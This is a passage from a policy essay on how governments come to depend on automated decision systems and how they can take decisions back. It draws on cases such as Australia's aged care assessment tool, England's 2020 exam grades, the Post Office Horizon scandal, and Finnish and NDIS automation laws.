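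GSA is now trying to reverse the cuts. *GSA looks to 'meaningfully increase' hiring to replenish its workforce* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that the agency offered 400 laid-off employees their jobs back and planned to hire another 400 people within six months. In November, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026) reported a further hiring drive in the agency's purchasing arm. An agency can therefore rebuild its headcount fairly quickly if it has the money and the will, but experience takes longer to replace. One employee told Government Executive that recovery from the "brain drain" would take a decade.

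### Records and procedures

A new official can learn from a manual if the office still has one that describes how to do the work without the program, but much of what experienced officials know was never in a manual. The federal personnel office lost 35% of its staff in just over a year, according to HR Dive, and MeriTalk reports that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of government service.

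An office may also stop collecting information that the program doesn't use. If the housing form no longer has a space for explanations, an official who takes over Anna's claim will see the same payroll total that led to the program's error.

Evidence on lost procedures in automated offices is scarce, but a similar loss occurred in the American nuclear weapons programme. In 2000 the government began planning to refurbish an old warhead that contains a secret material called Fogbank. Congress's audit office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had left. The agency eventually made Fogbank again, after a delay and millions of dollars in extra spending. Benefit rules are easier to reconstruct because the statute is public, but the knowledge of which documents to trust and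 whom to telephone is unwritten and harder to recover.

### Suppliers and connected systems

An office that depends on a supplier may be unable to change its own rules without the supplier's help, or its data and its employees' habits may fit only one product. Low prices can start this dependence. GSA's OneGov program has negotiated discounts with about twenty technology companies, and Nextgov/FCW reports that almost 3.4 million government users have access to AI products ordered through the program. Washington Technology describes some of these agreements as "relatively short-term deals" that GSA hopes to develop into longer ones. GSA had already extended some of the deals by August, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026).

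Discounts do not prove dependence, and having several suppliers should reduce it. GSA also runs a service that lets agencies try different AI tools, and more than 25 agencies were using it in June. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace Anthropic, an inconvenient but temporary delay.

Other systems that use a program's output can be a bigger obstacle than the supplier. If a childcare office's program checks every family against the housing office's records, the housing office cannot simply stop producing those records. In a city with twenty connected agencies, switching off one agency's program could require changes at the other nineteen, each with its own budget and little reason to hurry.

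Login.gov, the account Americans use to sign in to many federal websites, shows how removing AI can depend on keeping an older method. Other agencies rely on Login.gov to check who people are, so GSA could not close it without disrupting their services. But David Shive, GSA's chief innovation officer, told a conference that identity checks had worked well for a long time before the agency added AI to improve them. If the earlier method still works, GSA could remove the AI and leave the platform running.

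### Volumes that people could not handle

The fines agency in New South Wales recovered only A$11.5 million from the million or more automated bank orders it issued in 2019–20. If an official spent ten minutes on each of a million orders, the agency would need about 104 full-time officials. At an assumed A$100,000 each, they would cost almost as much as the orders brought in.

The agency could still go back to people if it sent fewer orders, since many of them were worth sending only while software made them cheap. The Independent Media Institute describes another high-volume system, Maven, which suggests targets to the US military. An official said that output had risen from fewer than 100 targets to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran. Human analysts may be unable to match that pace, but commanders could decide to strike fewer targets.

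Benefit claims are different because families file them. The housing office will receive 96,000 claims whether or not it has a program, so it needs 60 officials.

### Liability and people who benefit

An office can have a stronger motive to keep quiet about a faulty program as the harm grows, even though stopping early would cost the city least. If the housing program wrongly refuses 400 claims a month, at a cost of €1,500 to each family, the city owes another €600,000 every month, or €21.6 million after three years. Waiting another year adds €7.2 million, but stopping the program may reveal what the city already owes, and the official who stops it may have to explain why nobody did so earlier.

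The evidence that fear of liability keeps systems running is mostly indirect. Such fear could explain why Revenue NSW added a human sign-off instead of getting the legal advice the Ombudsman had suggested, but so could several other motives. The agency also had less to fear than one that had invented debts, because its debtors did owe their fines.

Some people also have good reasons to defend a system. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge, emphasises "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. For public software these can include the supplier, the finance ministry that has already counted the savings, and claimants who now get an answer in a day. The housing program decides 95% of claims correctly, so if it were switched off, most families would notice only a longer wait. The people it harms are fewer and poorer,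 and often don't know about one another.

The companies that review treatments for Medicare's WISeR pilot also have a direct interest in keeping it going, but a House committee still voted to cut off its funding.

### What would weaken lock-in

AI is making one kind of exit much easier, because coding agents can now move very large programs to a new language in days or months. This would once have taken a team a year or more. An agency could use these agents to leave a supplier, if its contract gives it access to the code and data. The agents could also read an old program, write out its rules in plain language, and test those rules against past cases. That would help recover lost procedures and find people like Anna, provided the payroll records still list back pay separately. But a faithful translation will keep every wrong rule in the original unless someone checks the rules against the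 statute.

Cheaper migration does not make it easier to return to human officials, and may make it harder. In Arthur's model, better and cheaper software raises a, which weakens an agency's preference for staff. If that preference falls from 6 to 4, the agency gives up its staffed process once automated agencies outnumber staffed ones by more than 8, rather than 12. AI agents could therefore make governments less dependent on particular suppliers but more dependent on automation in general.

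Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open and, according to Genus and Stirling, preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For Anna's city, that could mean separate programs that one office can switch off without disabling the rest, but families may then have to send the same payslip three times. A legislature can also set an expiry date for a system, or pay for repairs from a central fund so that an office can admit a mistake without losing its own budget.

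Deciding some cases by hand is probably the cheapest way to avoid losing the skill. The 12 officials left in the housing office can decide a fifth of its claims in an ordinary year. If the council needed 48 more, each of the 12 could train four recruits. Claims would pile up during the training, so it would be better to phase the program out over several months than to switch it off at once.

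## What happened when governments tried to take decisions back

Public bodies sometimes switch off their software or decide not to adopt it. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 such cases in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked researchers and campaign groups for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and studied 12 cases in depth.

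Agencies had put 31 of the 61 systems into use before dropping them. They dropped nine more after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or pauses, many of them on police use of facial recognition, although some of the police forces affected may already have tried the technology.

A cancellation usually had more than one cause. Redden and colleagues recorded 147 contributing factors across the 61 cases. The most common, in 31 cases, was officials' doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26 cancellations, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes to ban a technology rather than lawsuits.

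Officials have less reason to drop a tool whose mistakes fall on other people than one that does not work for them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused thousands of claimants of fraud and left them to prove their innocence. Like Robodebt, it kept running despite critical reviews, news coverage and legal challenges.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg found it easier to withdraw. It invited outsiders to evaluate a predictive policing system called PRECOBS during a trial, and their review informed its decision not to adopt the system.

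Most of the 61 systems helped officials investigate, accuse or punish people, with 32 used in policing and law and 12 in welfare fraud. This may be because such systems are easier to stop. An agency can turn off a fraud detector without making anyone wait for a benefit, but turning off a program that decides claims, like the one in Anna's housing office, soon leaves families waiting.

### How campaigns against software succeed

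*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted to end, including some run by private companies. The owners had abandoned 24, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers built a timeline for each system from public documents and looked for common stages.

The paper describes six stages: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People learn that a system exists or does harm, gather evidence, and publicise what they find. The owner then responds to the critics and decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it unchanged. "Death" covers what happens after the owner abandons the system. The stages can repeat or occur in a different order, and some cases skip a few.

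Publicity sometimes led governments to drop a system quickly. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment, and it decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story about the tool. Most owners who gave up a system did so by choice. Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

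Johnson and colleagues also found that chatbots and other stand-alone products were easier to abandon than systems on which other work depended. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. When courts ruled against the algorithm, officials had to rush to train human assessors. This fits the theory of lock-in, though Arkansas did manage the change.

Governments seldom remedied the harm from past decisions. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people who had sued over cuts to their care, but hundreds of others received nothing. Idaho's settlement was unusually generous because it guaranteed people the care budgets they had before the algorithm cut them.

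Neither study can show how often governments take decisions back, because nobody has a full list of the systems they might have abandoned. Both miss systems that were retired without a campaign or a news story, as most of the retired uses in the American inventory presumably were. They also miss harmful systems that nobody outside the agency has noticed.

The finding about publicity has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases partly because plenty of public information was available, so all of them were fairly visible. Within that group, owners responded more often to the most visible criticism. This is useful evidence about campaigns, but not about what usually happens to systems that never attract one. The researchers acknowledge that the public record may also omit an owner's real reasons, such as cost.

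### Australia's aged care tool

The Australian government pays for nursing, cleaning, physiotherapy and other help that lets older people stay in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025 it has done this through the Support at Home programme, which has eight main levels of funding, from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the applicant's priority.

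The technology is simple. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as a "rules-based algorithm". The tool is unusual because the assessor cannot change the result.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decision, even if they judge it clinically inappropriate. The official who approved bank orders in New South Wales had the legal power to refuse them but knew almost nothing about the debtors. Aged care assessors lack that power, but they have spoken to the applicant and may have noticed something the form does not ask about, which is when people are most likely to improve on software.

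#### How the override disappeared

*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard that in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. That was about a year and a half before the change took effect, and before Parliament passed the new Aged Care Act in November 2024. Yet HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to be able to use their clinical judgement, and that the government removed this ability without announcing it. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

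Officials knew about the override issue before the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email of 14 October 2025, marked high importance, with the subject "Dot points on override". A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to override the tool.

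The removal was therefore deliberate, but few people outside government seem to have known about it. In the terms used for Robodebt, the rule was implicit at first and not accidental.

How well the department tested the tool is in dispute. Aged Care Guide reports that questioning of officials at a Senate hearing revealed that the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm that sets funding. Both accounts could be true, because a trial of the questions does not test the algorithm that turns answers into funding. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

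#### What the reviews show

People asked for 989 reviews of the tool's decisions in its first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system. The monthly rate rose about fourteenfold, from 14 to 198. The figures come from department officials, as reported in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, a politician from the opposition Coalition.

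That jump is evidence of dissatisfaction, though some of it may reflect publicity or confusion about a new programme. The outcomes are more informative. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 came from people without legal standing to ask.

When reviewers ruled on the decision itself, they changed it 59% of the time. This is not the tool's error rate, because people with a clear grievance are more likely to ask for a review. But it suggests that a review often helps those who get one. Many others may not ask, since applicants are old and often ill, and some may not realise that their level is too low.

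#### The case for one standard

The department makes a serious argument that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Suppose the government has A$30 million for home care and the average package costs A$30,000, so 1,000 people receive one. If assessors use an override to raise the average by 10%, the same money pays for 909 people and the other 91 have to wait. The assessors who increased the packages would not meet the people left waiting.

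Overrides can also be inconsistent, as they were among the American judges Green described. An articulate applicant, or one whose daughter argues hard for her, might do better with a sympathetic assessor than someone who plays down her difficulties.

However, the tool is consistent only about what its questions cover. Two people who give the same answers get the same level, even if one has needs that the questions miss. The argument for consistency is therefore strongest if the algorithm predicts people's needs well, and nobody has shown how well it does. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often it was wrong.

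Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies have compared the tool's assessments with the services people went on to need. Without such studies, neither the department nor its critics can show how an override would affect the quality of decisions. The article also argues that the tool combines 11 separate assessments whose errors compound, but this argument is weaker because independent errors can also cancel out.

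#### Attempts to restore human judgement

Opposition grew through 2026. In February the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. In April the Ombudsman announced his investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

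In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool by his own department. The review did not cover human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). The department agreed to let assessors correct errors in a completed assessment, but critics called this a workaround (The Medical Republic, *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*).

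Editing lets an assessor correct a wrong answer, but it doesn't help someone whose answers are all correct and whose level is still too low. Assessors could also use editing as an unofficial override if they learn which answers produce the level they think is right. The department would then have less consistency than it wanted and less accurate records. An open override with written reasons would at least show where assessors disagree with the tool.

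The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Ryan also accused the department of blaming assessors for bad results. Green had warned of this kind of blame-shifting, although the officials in his examples were at least formally allowed to override the software.

Senator Anne Ruston, the Coalition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. According to the petition, the Senate has passed it and the Labor government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The parties' positions seem to depend partly on who is in office. A Coalition government created Robodebt, and a Labor government set up the royal commission that condemned it. The Ombudsman has now found that the department under Labor has not complied with two of that commission's recommendations, one on explaining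 automated decisions and letting people challenge them, and one on having a body to audit them.

The bill also changes the question of authorisation, because the government has now chosen the tool in public and voters can hold the government responsible. In November 2025 hardly anyone outside government knew that the override had been removed. By late 2026 one elected chamber had, if the petition is right, voted to restore it, and the government had used its majority in the other chamber to prevent this.

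#### What the government has offered instead

The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law that would let the officials responsible for assessments substitute their own decision if an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases.

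The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This may help people with rare conditions. But an applicant with ordinary needs who is placed one level too low may struggle to show that her circumstances are exceptional, even though such errors could be the most common.

On 6 October 2026 the department also published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels, although the Ombudsman thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce results from that information. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes reports that the government will publish the findings and table them in Parliament.

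### England's exam grades

Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), which announced the study of 61 cancelled systems, mentioned two British controversies. The one over exam grades ended in days, while the one over the Post Office's Horizon software took decades to end.

When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used an algorithm to keep results in line with earlier years. For most classes, the algorithm calculated a distribution of grades mainly from the school's recent results, adjusted it for the pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades according to the teachers' rankings. If nobody at a school had recently achieved an A in chemistry, even an outstanding pupil there might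 not get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they tend to have more of them.

On Thursday 13 August, pupils received their A-level results, which universities use to decide admissions. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, or roughly 280,000. Pupils protested in the streets. On Monday 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave each pupil the teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher.

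This is one of the few cases Johnson and colleagues found in which an owner had reissued past decisions on a large scale. Reissuing them was easy because teachers had already submitted a grade for every pupil, which the exam boards could use instead without recruiting anyone or reopening any files.

The new grades were not obviously more accurate. The share of A-levels graded A or higher rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and universities had to find places for many more qualified applicants. The government gave up a national grading standard to avoid visible injustice to individuals. It has so far made the opposite choice in aged care, where being more generous would directly cost it money.

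### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Post Office, a state-owned company, introduced the Horizon accounting software in its branches from 1999. Horizon recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster who ran the branch to make up the difference. In many cases it also prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

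The Post Office accused sub-postmasters on the basis of Horizon's figures, which it treated as correct, so a bug could lead to a debt or a criminal charge. English courts made this worse from 2000 by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters could not get the records that might have provided that evidence.

The company that built Horizon, now part of Fujitsu, knew of bugs from early on. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, and investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects in 2013. Prosecutions based on Horizon continued until about 2015, by which time courts had convicted more than 900 people. A High Court judge ruled only in 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute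 in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

Branches were still using Horizon in 2025, after earlier attempts to replace it had failed. The Post Office could not simply turn it off, because thousands of branches needed something to record their sales. But it could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof at any time, without changing any code. The difficulty of replacing the software did not force anyone to prosecute, and it does little to explain why the accusations continued.

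### Welfare penalties that outlived the law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework checks whether unemployed people on benefits attend appointments and look for work, and penalises those who do not. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law to let officials decide whether to cancel a payment in certain cases. The departments that ran the framework did not change the software to match, and it kept cancelling payments automatically.

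Parliament had in effect taken the decision back from an automated system, but the system went on cancelling payments for 27 months, until July 2024. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found the cancellations unlawful. His report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, said that losing this income was likely to have had a "profound, if not catastrophic impact". Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 cancellations, while Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, reports more than 1,000.

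This case clearly meets the test for a parallel system, because the statute allowed a person to show mercy, the software did not, and the agencies followed the software. Section 6A, the general permission for computer decisions, did not make these cancellations lawful, just as it had not made Robodebt lawful. Anderson also found that the employment department had not yet set up the digital protections framework that the law required.

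The department later released an independent review of whether the rules in its code had a clear basis in law and policy, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. If an agency doesn't know which lines of code apply a given section of a statute, it won't know what to rewrite when Parliament amends that section.

The cancellations stayed suspended for more than two years, with plans to resume them in October 2026. The suspension caused fairly little disruption, because the people affected kept their benefits in the meantime and no queue formed. The rest of the framework continued, and Brookes described mounting pressure on the government to halt it.

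### Why some decisions came back sooner

| | Exam grades | Aged care | Welfare penalties | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people could see | Their teachers' grades and their own, on the same day | Their level, but not how the tool reached it | A cancelled payment, but not the outdated code | A shortfall in their own branch |
| Scale | About 280,000 lowered grades in one morning | 989 requests for review in five months | About 36 cancellations a month | About one conviction a week for 16 years |
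| Human alternative | Teachers' grades already on file | Assessors who already interview applicants | Officials with the legal power to choose | People could investigate shortfalls, but not replace the accounts |
| Who could stop it | The education secretary and Ofqual | Parliament, where the government controls one chamber | The employment department | The Post Office, which also prosecuted |
| Time until reversal | 4 days | None after 13 months | 27 months | About 16 years for prosecutions |

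The table suggests that governments were more likely to reverse a decision when its harm was visible and affected many people at once, even if the total harm was smaller. Pupils could compare results with their classmates within minutes and find that thousands of others had the same complaint. Horizon's victims lost far more than a grade, but they were affected one branch at a time. Each sub-postmaster saw only her own accounts, and the Post Office told many that nobody else was having trouble.

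The exam reversal could happen overnight because a human alternative still existed, but having one has not been enough in aged care. Human assessors are still employed there, under contracts that the Australian National Audit Office values at A$1.5 billion over five years. The government could restore their judgement without switching the tool off or rebuilding a lost workforce, but it would have to accept less control over spending. Keeping skilled staff does not return decisions to them if the people with the power to do so prefer the software's answer.

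The power to stop a system is also of little use if the person who holds it does not hear about the problem or has a reason to ignore it. The education secretary faced angry parents across the country. The Post Office was investigator, prosecutor and alleged victim, so admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have undermined the convictions it had won.

These explanations fit the four cases, but others might too. If each of the four features is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The exam reversal combined high visibility, huge numbers of people affected, a ready alternative and a minister who could act, so nobody can tell from this case which mattered most. The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample of public software. They differed politically too, since the exam dispute threatened university places that pupils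 needed within weeks.

A few cases are better at disproving general claims than at showing how common these failures are. The aged care case shows that decisions may not return to people even when trained staff remain, and the welfare penalties show that changing the law may not be enough. Horizon shows that an agency may keep relying on software after it has evidence of serious faults. To learn how common such failures are, researchers would need to start from a list that includes systems that caused no scandal as well as those that did. They could draw a random sample of retired and active uses from the American inventory and ask each agency why it stopped or carried on.

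## Ways to authorise automation deliberately and keep it revocable

An accidental regime exists only while four conditions hold: software decides what people get, people cannot avoid it by going elsewhere, no elected body chose the system as a whole, and every step towards it was defensible. Removing any one condition ends the accidental regime, although the result may still be harsh. Governments have several instruments for removing these conditions, most of which address only one or two.

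### General statutes on automated decisions

Finland's constitution requires every exercise of public power to be based on an act of parliament, and it makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. In 2018 and 2019 parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, applied these rules to plans for automated decisions at the immigration service. It was unclear which official would answer for a mistake if software decided a case. The committee had the provisions removed and called for a general law. In November 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax authority's automated assessments on similar grounds.

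The general law took effect on 1 May 2023. An agency may let software decide a case only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already supplied that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules. Before using the system, the agency must formally decide to deploy it and record who is responsible for it. The agency must also tell people that software decided their case and, unless they got what they asked for, let them ask a person to reconsider the decision free of charge.

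Such a law would force the housing office in Anna's city to decide whether back pay calls for judgement. If the office decided that it does, an official would have to look at her claim. If the office preferred a fixed rule, a named person would have to answer for it. But each agency decides for itself which cases need no judgement, and the law covers only decisions that software makes alone, so it does not apply to a score that ranks claims for officials. Parliament has also set limits for every program without considering how the programs combine.

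Australia has mostly authorised automated decisions one statute at a time. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, report that by 2024, 46 provisions let computers make decisions, many without safeguards. The Robodebt royal commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework. A public consultation followed from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025).

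In July 2026 the Australian Government again promised to develop a framework, in a single item of its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The announcement does not mention a statute. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of a code of practice for the whole public service. A code could be in place sooner than a statute, but a later government could weaken it without a vote.

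Independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a binding alternative. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 7 September, that would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would regulate automation that other laws authorise and grant no new power to automate. This keeps a law meant to restrain agencies from becoming a general permission to automate.

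### Approving each use for a limited time

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, proposes that the state approve each AI system for specified uses only. An agency that wanted to use a system for something else would need a new approval. This is one of the few proposals that could cover the links between offices. If the rule treated copying a record as a new use, the childcare office would have needed approval before using the housing office's finding to suspend Anna's subsidy.

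Some American cities already require approval for each surveillance technology. Since 2019, departments in San Francisco have needed the city's legislature to approve each technology and a policy for its use. In March 2024 voters loosened the rule for the police, who may now use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy. The voters were entitled to do that, but a department can come to depend on a system within a year.

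A legislature would also lack the time to approve every use itself. If a committee of Congress spent ten hours a week on approvals and one hour on each use, it would need about 45 weeks for the 445 federal uses that agencies rated high-impact, and almost seven years for the full list of 3,611. The legislature would therefore have to leave most approvals to someone else. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an independent authority accountable to Parliament, and sorts tasks by how much cases vary and whether a mistake could interfere with someone's human rights. Parliament could keep approval of the most serious group for itself.

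For systems that pose a high risk to human rights, Mackenzie-Gray Scott also wants sunset clauses, which end a permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. With such a clause, a system stops instead of continuing by default if the legislature does nothing.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record in other fields. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date. This forced Congress to decide whether to keep them, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which allowed the government to demand business records, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it.

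An expiry date doesn't make a program revocable in practice if the agency has no other way to do the work. Anna's housing office has too few officials left to decide every claim by hand, so the council would probably renew the program even if it wanted to end it. The council could make ending the program a practical option by requiring the office to keep enough trained staff to take over gradually, and by holding the renewal vote several months before the expiry date.

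Regular audits, the third part of the proposal, would give legislators findings to consider before they vote. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, it found that only three met all its basic requirements. However, auditing programs one at a time can miss harm that arises from how they interact.

### Public registers

A legislature can hardly approve or audit systems it has never heard of, a problem the New South Wales Ombudsman encountered with the automated bank orders. A register helps with this, but it does not remove any of the conditions for an accidental regime.

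In January 2023 the NSW Ombudsman began to map automated decisions across the state's public sector. Its *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2023) explains that every state department supported the project and that the office did not use its investigative powers. The results, published in March 2024, covered 275 systems that agencies and councils said they were using or planning. Since the map relied on what they chose to report, the true number was probably higher.

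The Dutch register has large gaps, and making entries compulsory would not necessarily fill them. Britain made entries compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but *The Guardian* reported that November that no department had registered a system since. Auditors can improve a register by checking it against contracts and payments, which agencies have to record anyway.

Even a complete register could list the housing and childcare programs on separate pages without showing that one copies the other. Each system's entry should therefore state which systems supply its data and which use its output.

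### Rules the executive sets for itself

The White House budget office issued the American rules for high-impact AI, and Congress did not vote on their content. The rules require agencies to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

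An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system only after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office, publish a summary and reconsider it every year.

These rules make careless steps harder to defend. If the manager of a benefits program skipped the required test without a waiver, nobody could later call the result an accident in which everyone acted sensibly. Waivers are also better than informal exceptions because they leave a record with a name on it.

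But the officer who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it. An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that its system is not high-impact. Compliance is doubtful even for systems classified as high-impact, since most of those in operation lacked some of the required risk information.

The executive can also rewrite its own rules. The Biden administration had set a December 2024 deadline for similar safeguards. The Trump administration replaced that policy in April 2025 and gave agencies another year.

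New South Wales also relied on a policy. Its 2022 framework for checking AI projects applied if a project cost more than A$5 million, drew on a particular state fund, or still carried at least a medium risk after precautions. The NSW Ombudsman found no public information on how many agencies had completed the compulsory self-assessments.

### Reviewing many systems together

None of these instruments requires anyone to look at the combined effect. Environmental law offers a model. Since 2004, EU countries have had to assess the cumulative effects of many public plans, because several developments that each do tolerable damage to a river can together ruin it.

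An auditor of public software could first list the records that one agency copies from another, then trace real cases through those links. A small sample can be enough. Suppose the auditor finds 200 households that the housing office wrongly refused. If the childcare office makes its own mistakes in 5% of cases, about ten of those households should also have lost their childcare subsidy. If all 200 have lost it, the childcare office is almost certainly copying the housing office's errors. The auditor would then report the link to the council, which could cut it, require an official to check copied records, or vote to keep it.

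Such a review directly addresses the fact that nobody chose the system as a whole, but it is largely untested on government software. Agencies would have to let an auditor match their records, which creates a privacy risk, and there could be hundreds of links to check. The auditor could start with links that can stop a payment without anyone reading the file.

A citizens' assembly could help with the value judgements. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, let them question experts for several days, and ask them for recommendations. In 2019, two British citizens' juries with 36 members in total considered when an AI system should have to provide explanations, even if that made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy in two medical examples, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.

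An assembly in Anna's city could similarly discuss how many honest families the offices should be allowed to wrongly suspect for each fraud they catch. Its answer would be better informed than a survey's. The assembly still could not authorise anything, because voters do not elect its members and cannot remove them. Politicians may also ignore its proposals. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter", but the government then rejected or weakened many of them.

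### Australia's disability insurance vote

In August 2026 Australia's parliament expressly authorised automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 774,000 people. The clauses were a small part of a bill intended mainly to slow growth in the scheme's costs.

According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the head of the agency that runs the scheme may use computer programs under four listed sections, which cover payments, claims, maximum prices and the grouping of supports in existing plans. The agency already processes over 660,000 claims a day, many of them with computers, so Parliament was partly approving what the agency already did. The case for automating this work is strong, because processing the claims by hand at five minutes each would occupy 6,875 people for eight hours every day.

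The minister may extend automation to any other section of the act by legislative instrument, a rule that either chamber can strike down. If the new section involves judgement, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The government is considering automated decisions on whether applicants meet the age and residence requirements. It has also left open what role computers will play in a new method of setting people's budgets. Brennan and colleagues objected that the minister could in theory use this power to automate the entire scheme. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let software make discretionary decisions.

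Before software may make decisions under the act, the agency head must publish a procedure that lists objective circumstances and the result that always follows from each. For example, the software could approve a cheap aid that is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A case that fits none of the listed circumstances goes to a person. This resembles the Finnish requirement for rules that people write in advance. But Brennan and colleagues point out that Parliament cannot strike down these procedures. Parliament can therefore control which sections software may apply, but the agency head writes the rules that the software follows.

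#### Correcting mistakes

The agency head can replace a wrong automated decision and backdate the new one, which helps to repair the harm, but nobody else in the agency may use this power. Even if just one claim in 10,000 needed such a correction, the agency head would have 66 to make each day.

In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) writes that the bill removes the right of appeal, but according to the memorandum, an automated decision carries the same rights of review as one the agency head makes. Brennan and colleagues worried more narrowly that separate rules for the new budgets would stop the review tribunal from changing a plan directly.

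An automated decision also remains valid even if the agency head failed to take reasonable steps to check the program, or the agency forgot to say that a computer had made the decision. The government argues that people's payments would otherwise be uncertain, which is a good reason to protect payments but a weaker one to protect refusals.

The permission has no end date. Many Australian legislative instruments expire after about ten years, but those made under the NDIS act do not, because the scheme is a joint arrangement with the states. An independent review of the amendments must begin in October 2027, but automation is not among the six subjects the act requires it to consider.

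#### How closely Parliament looked

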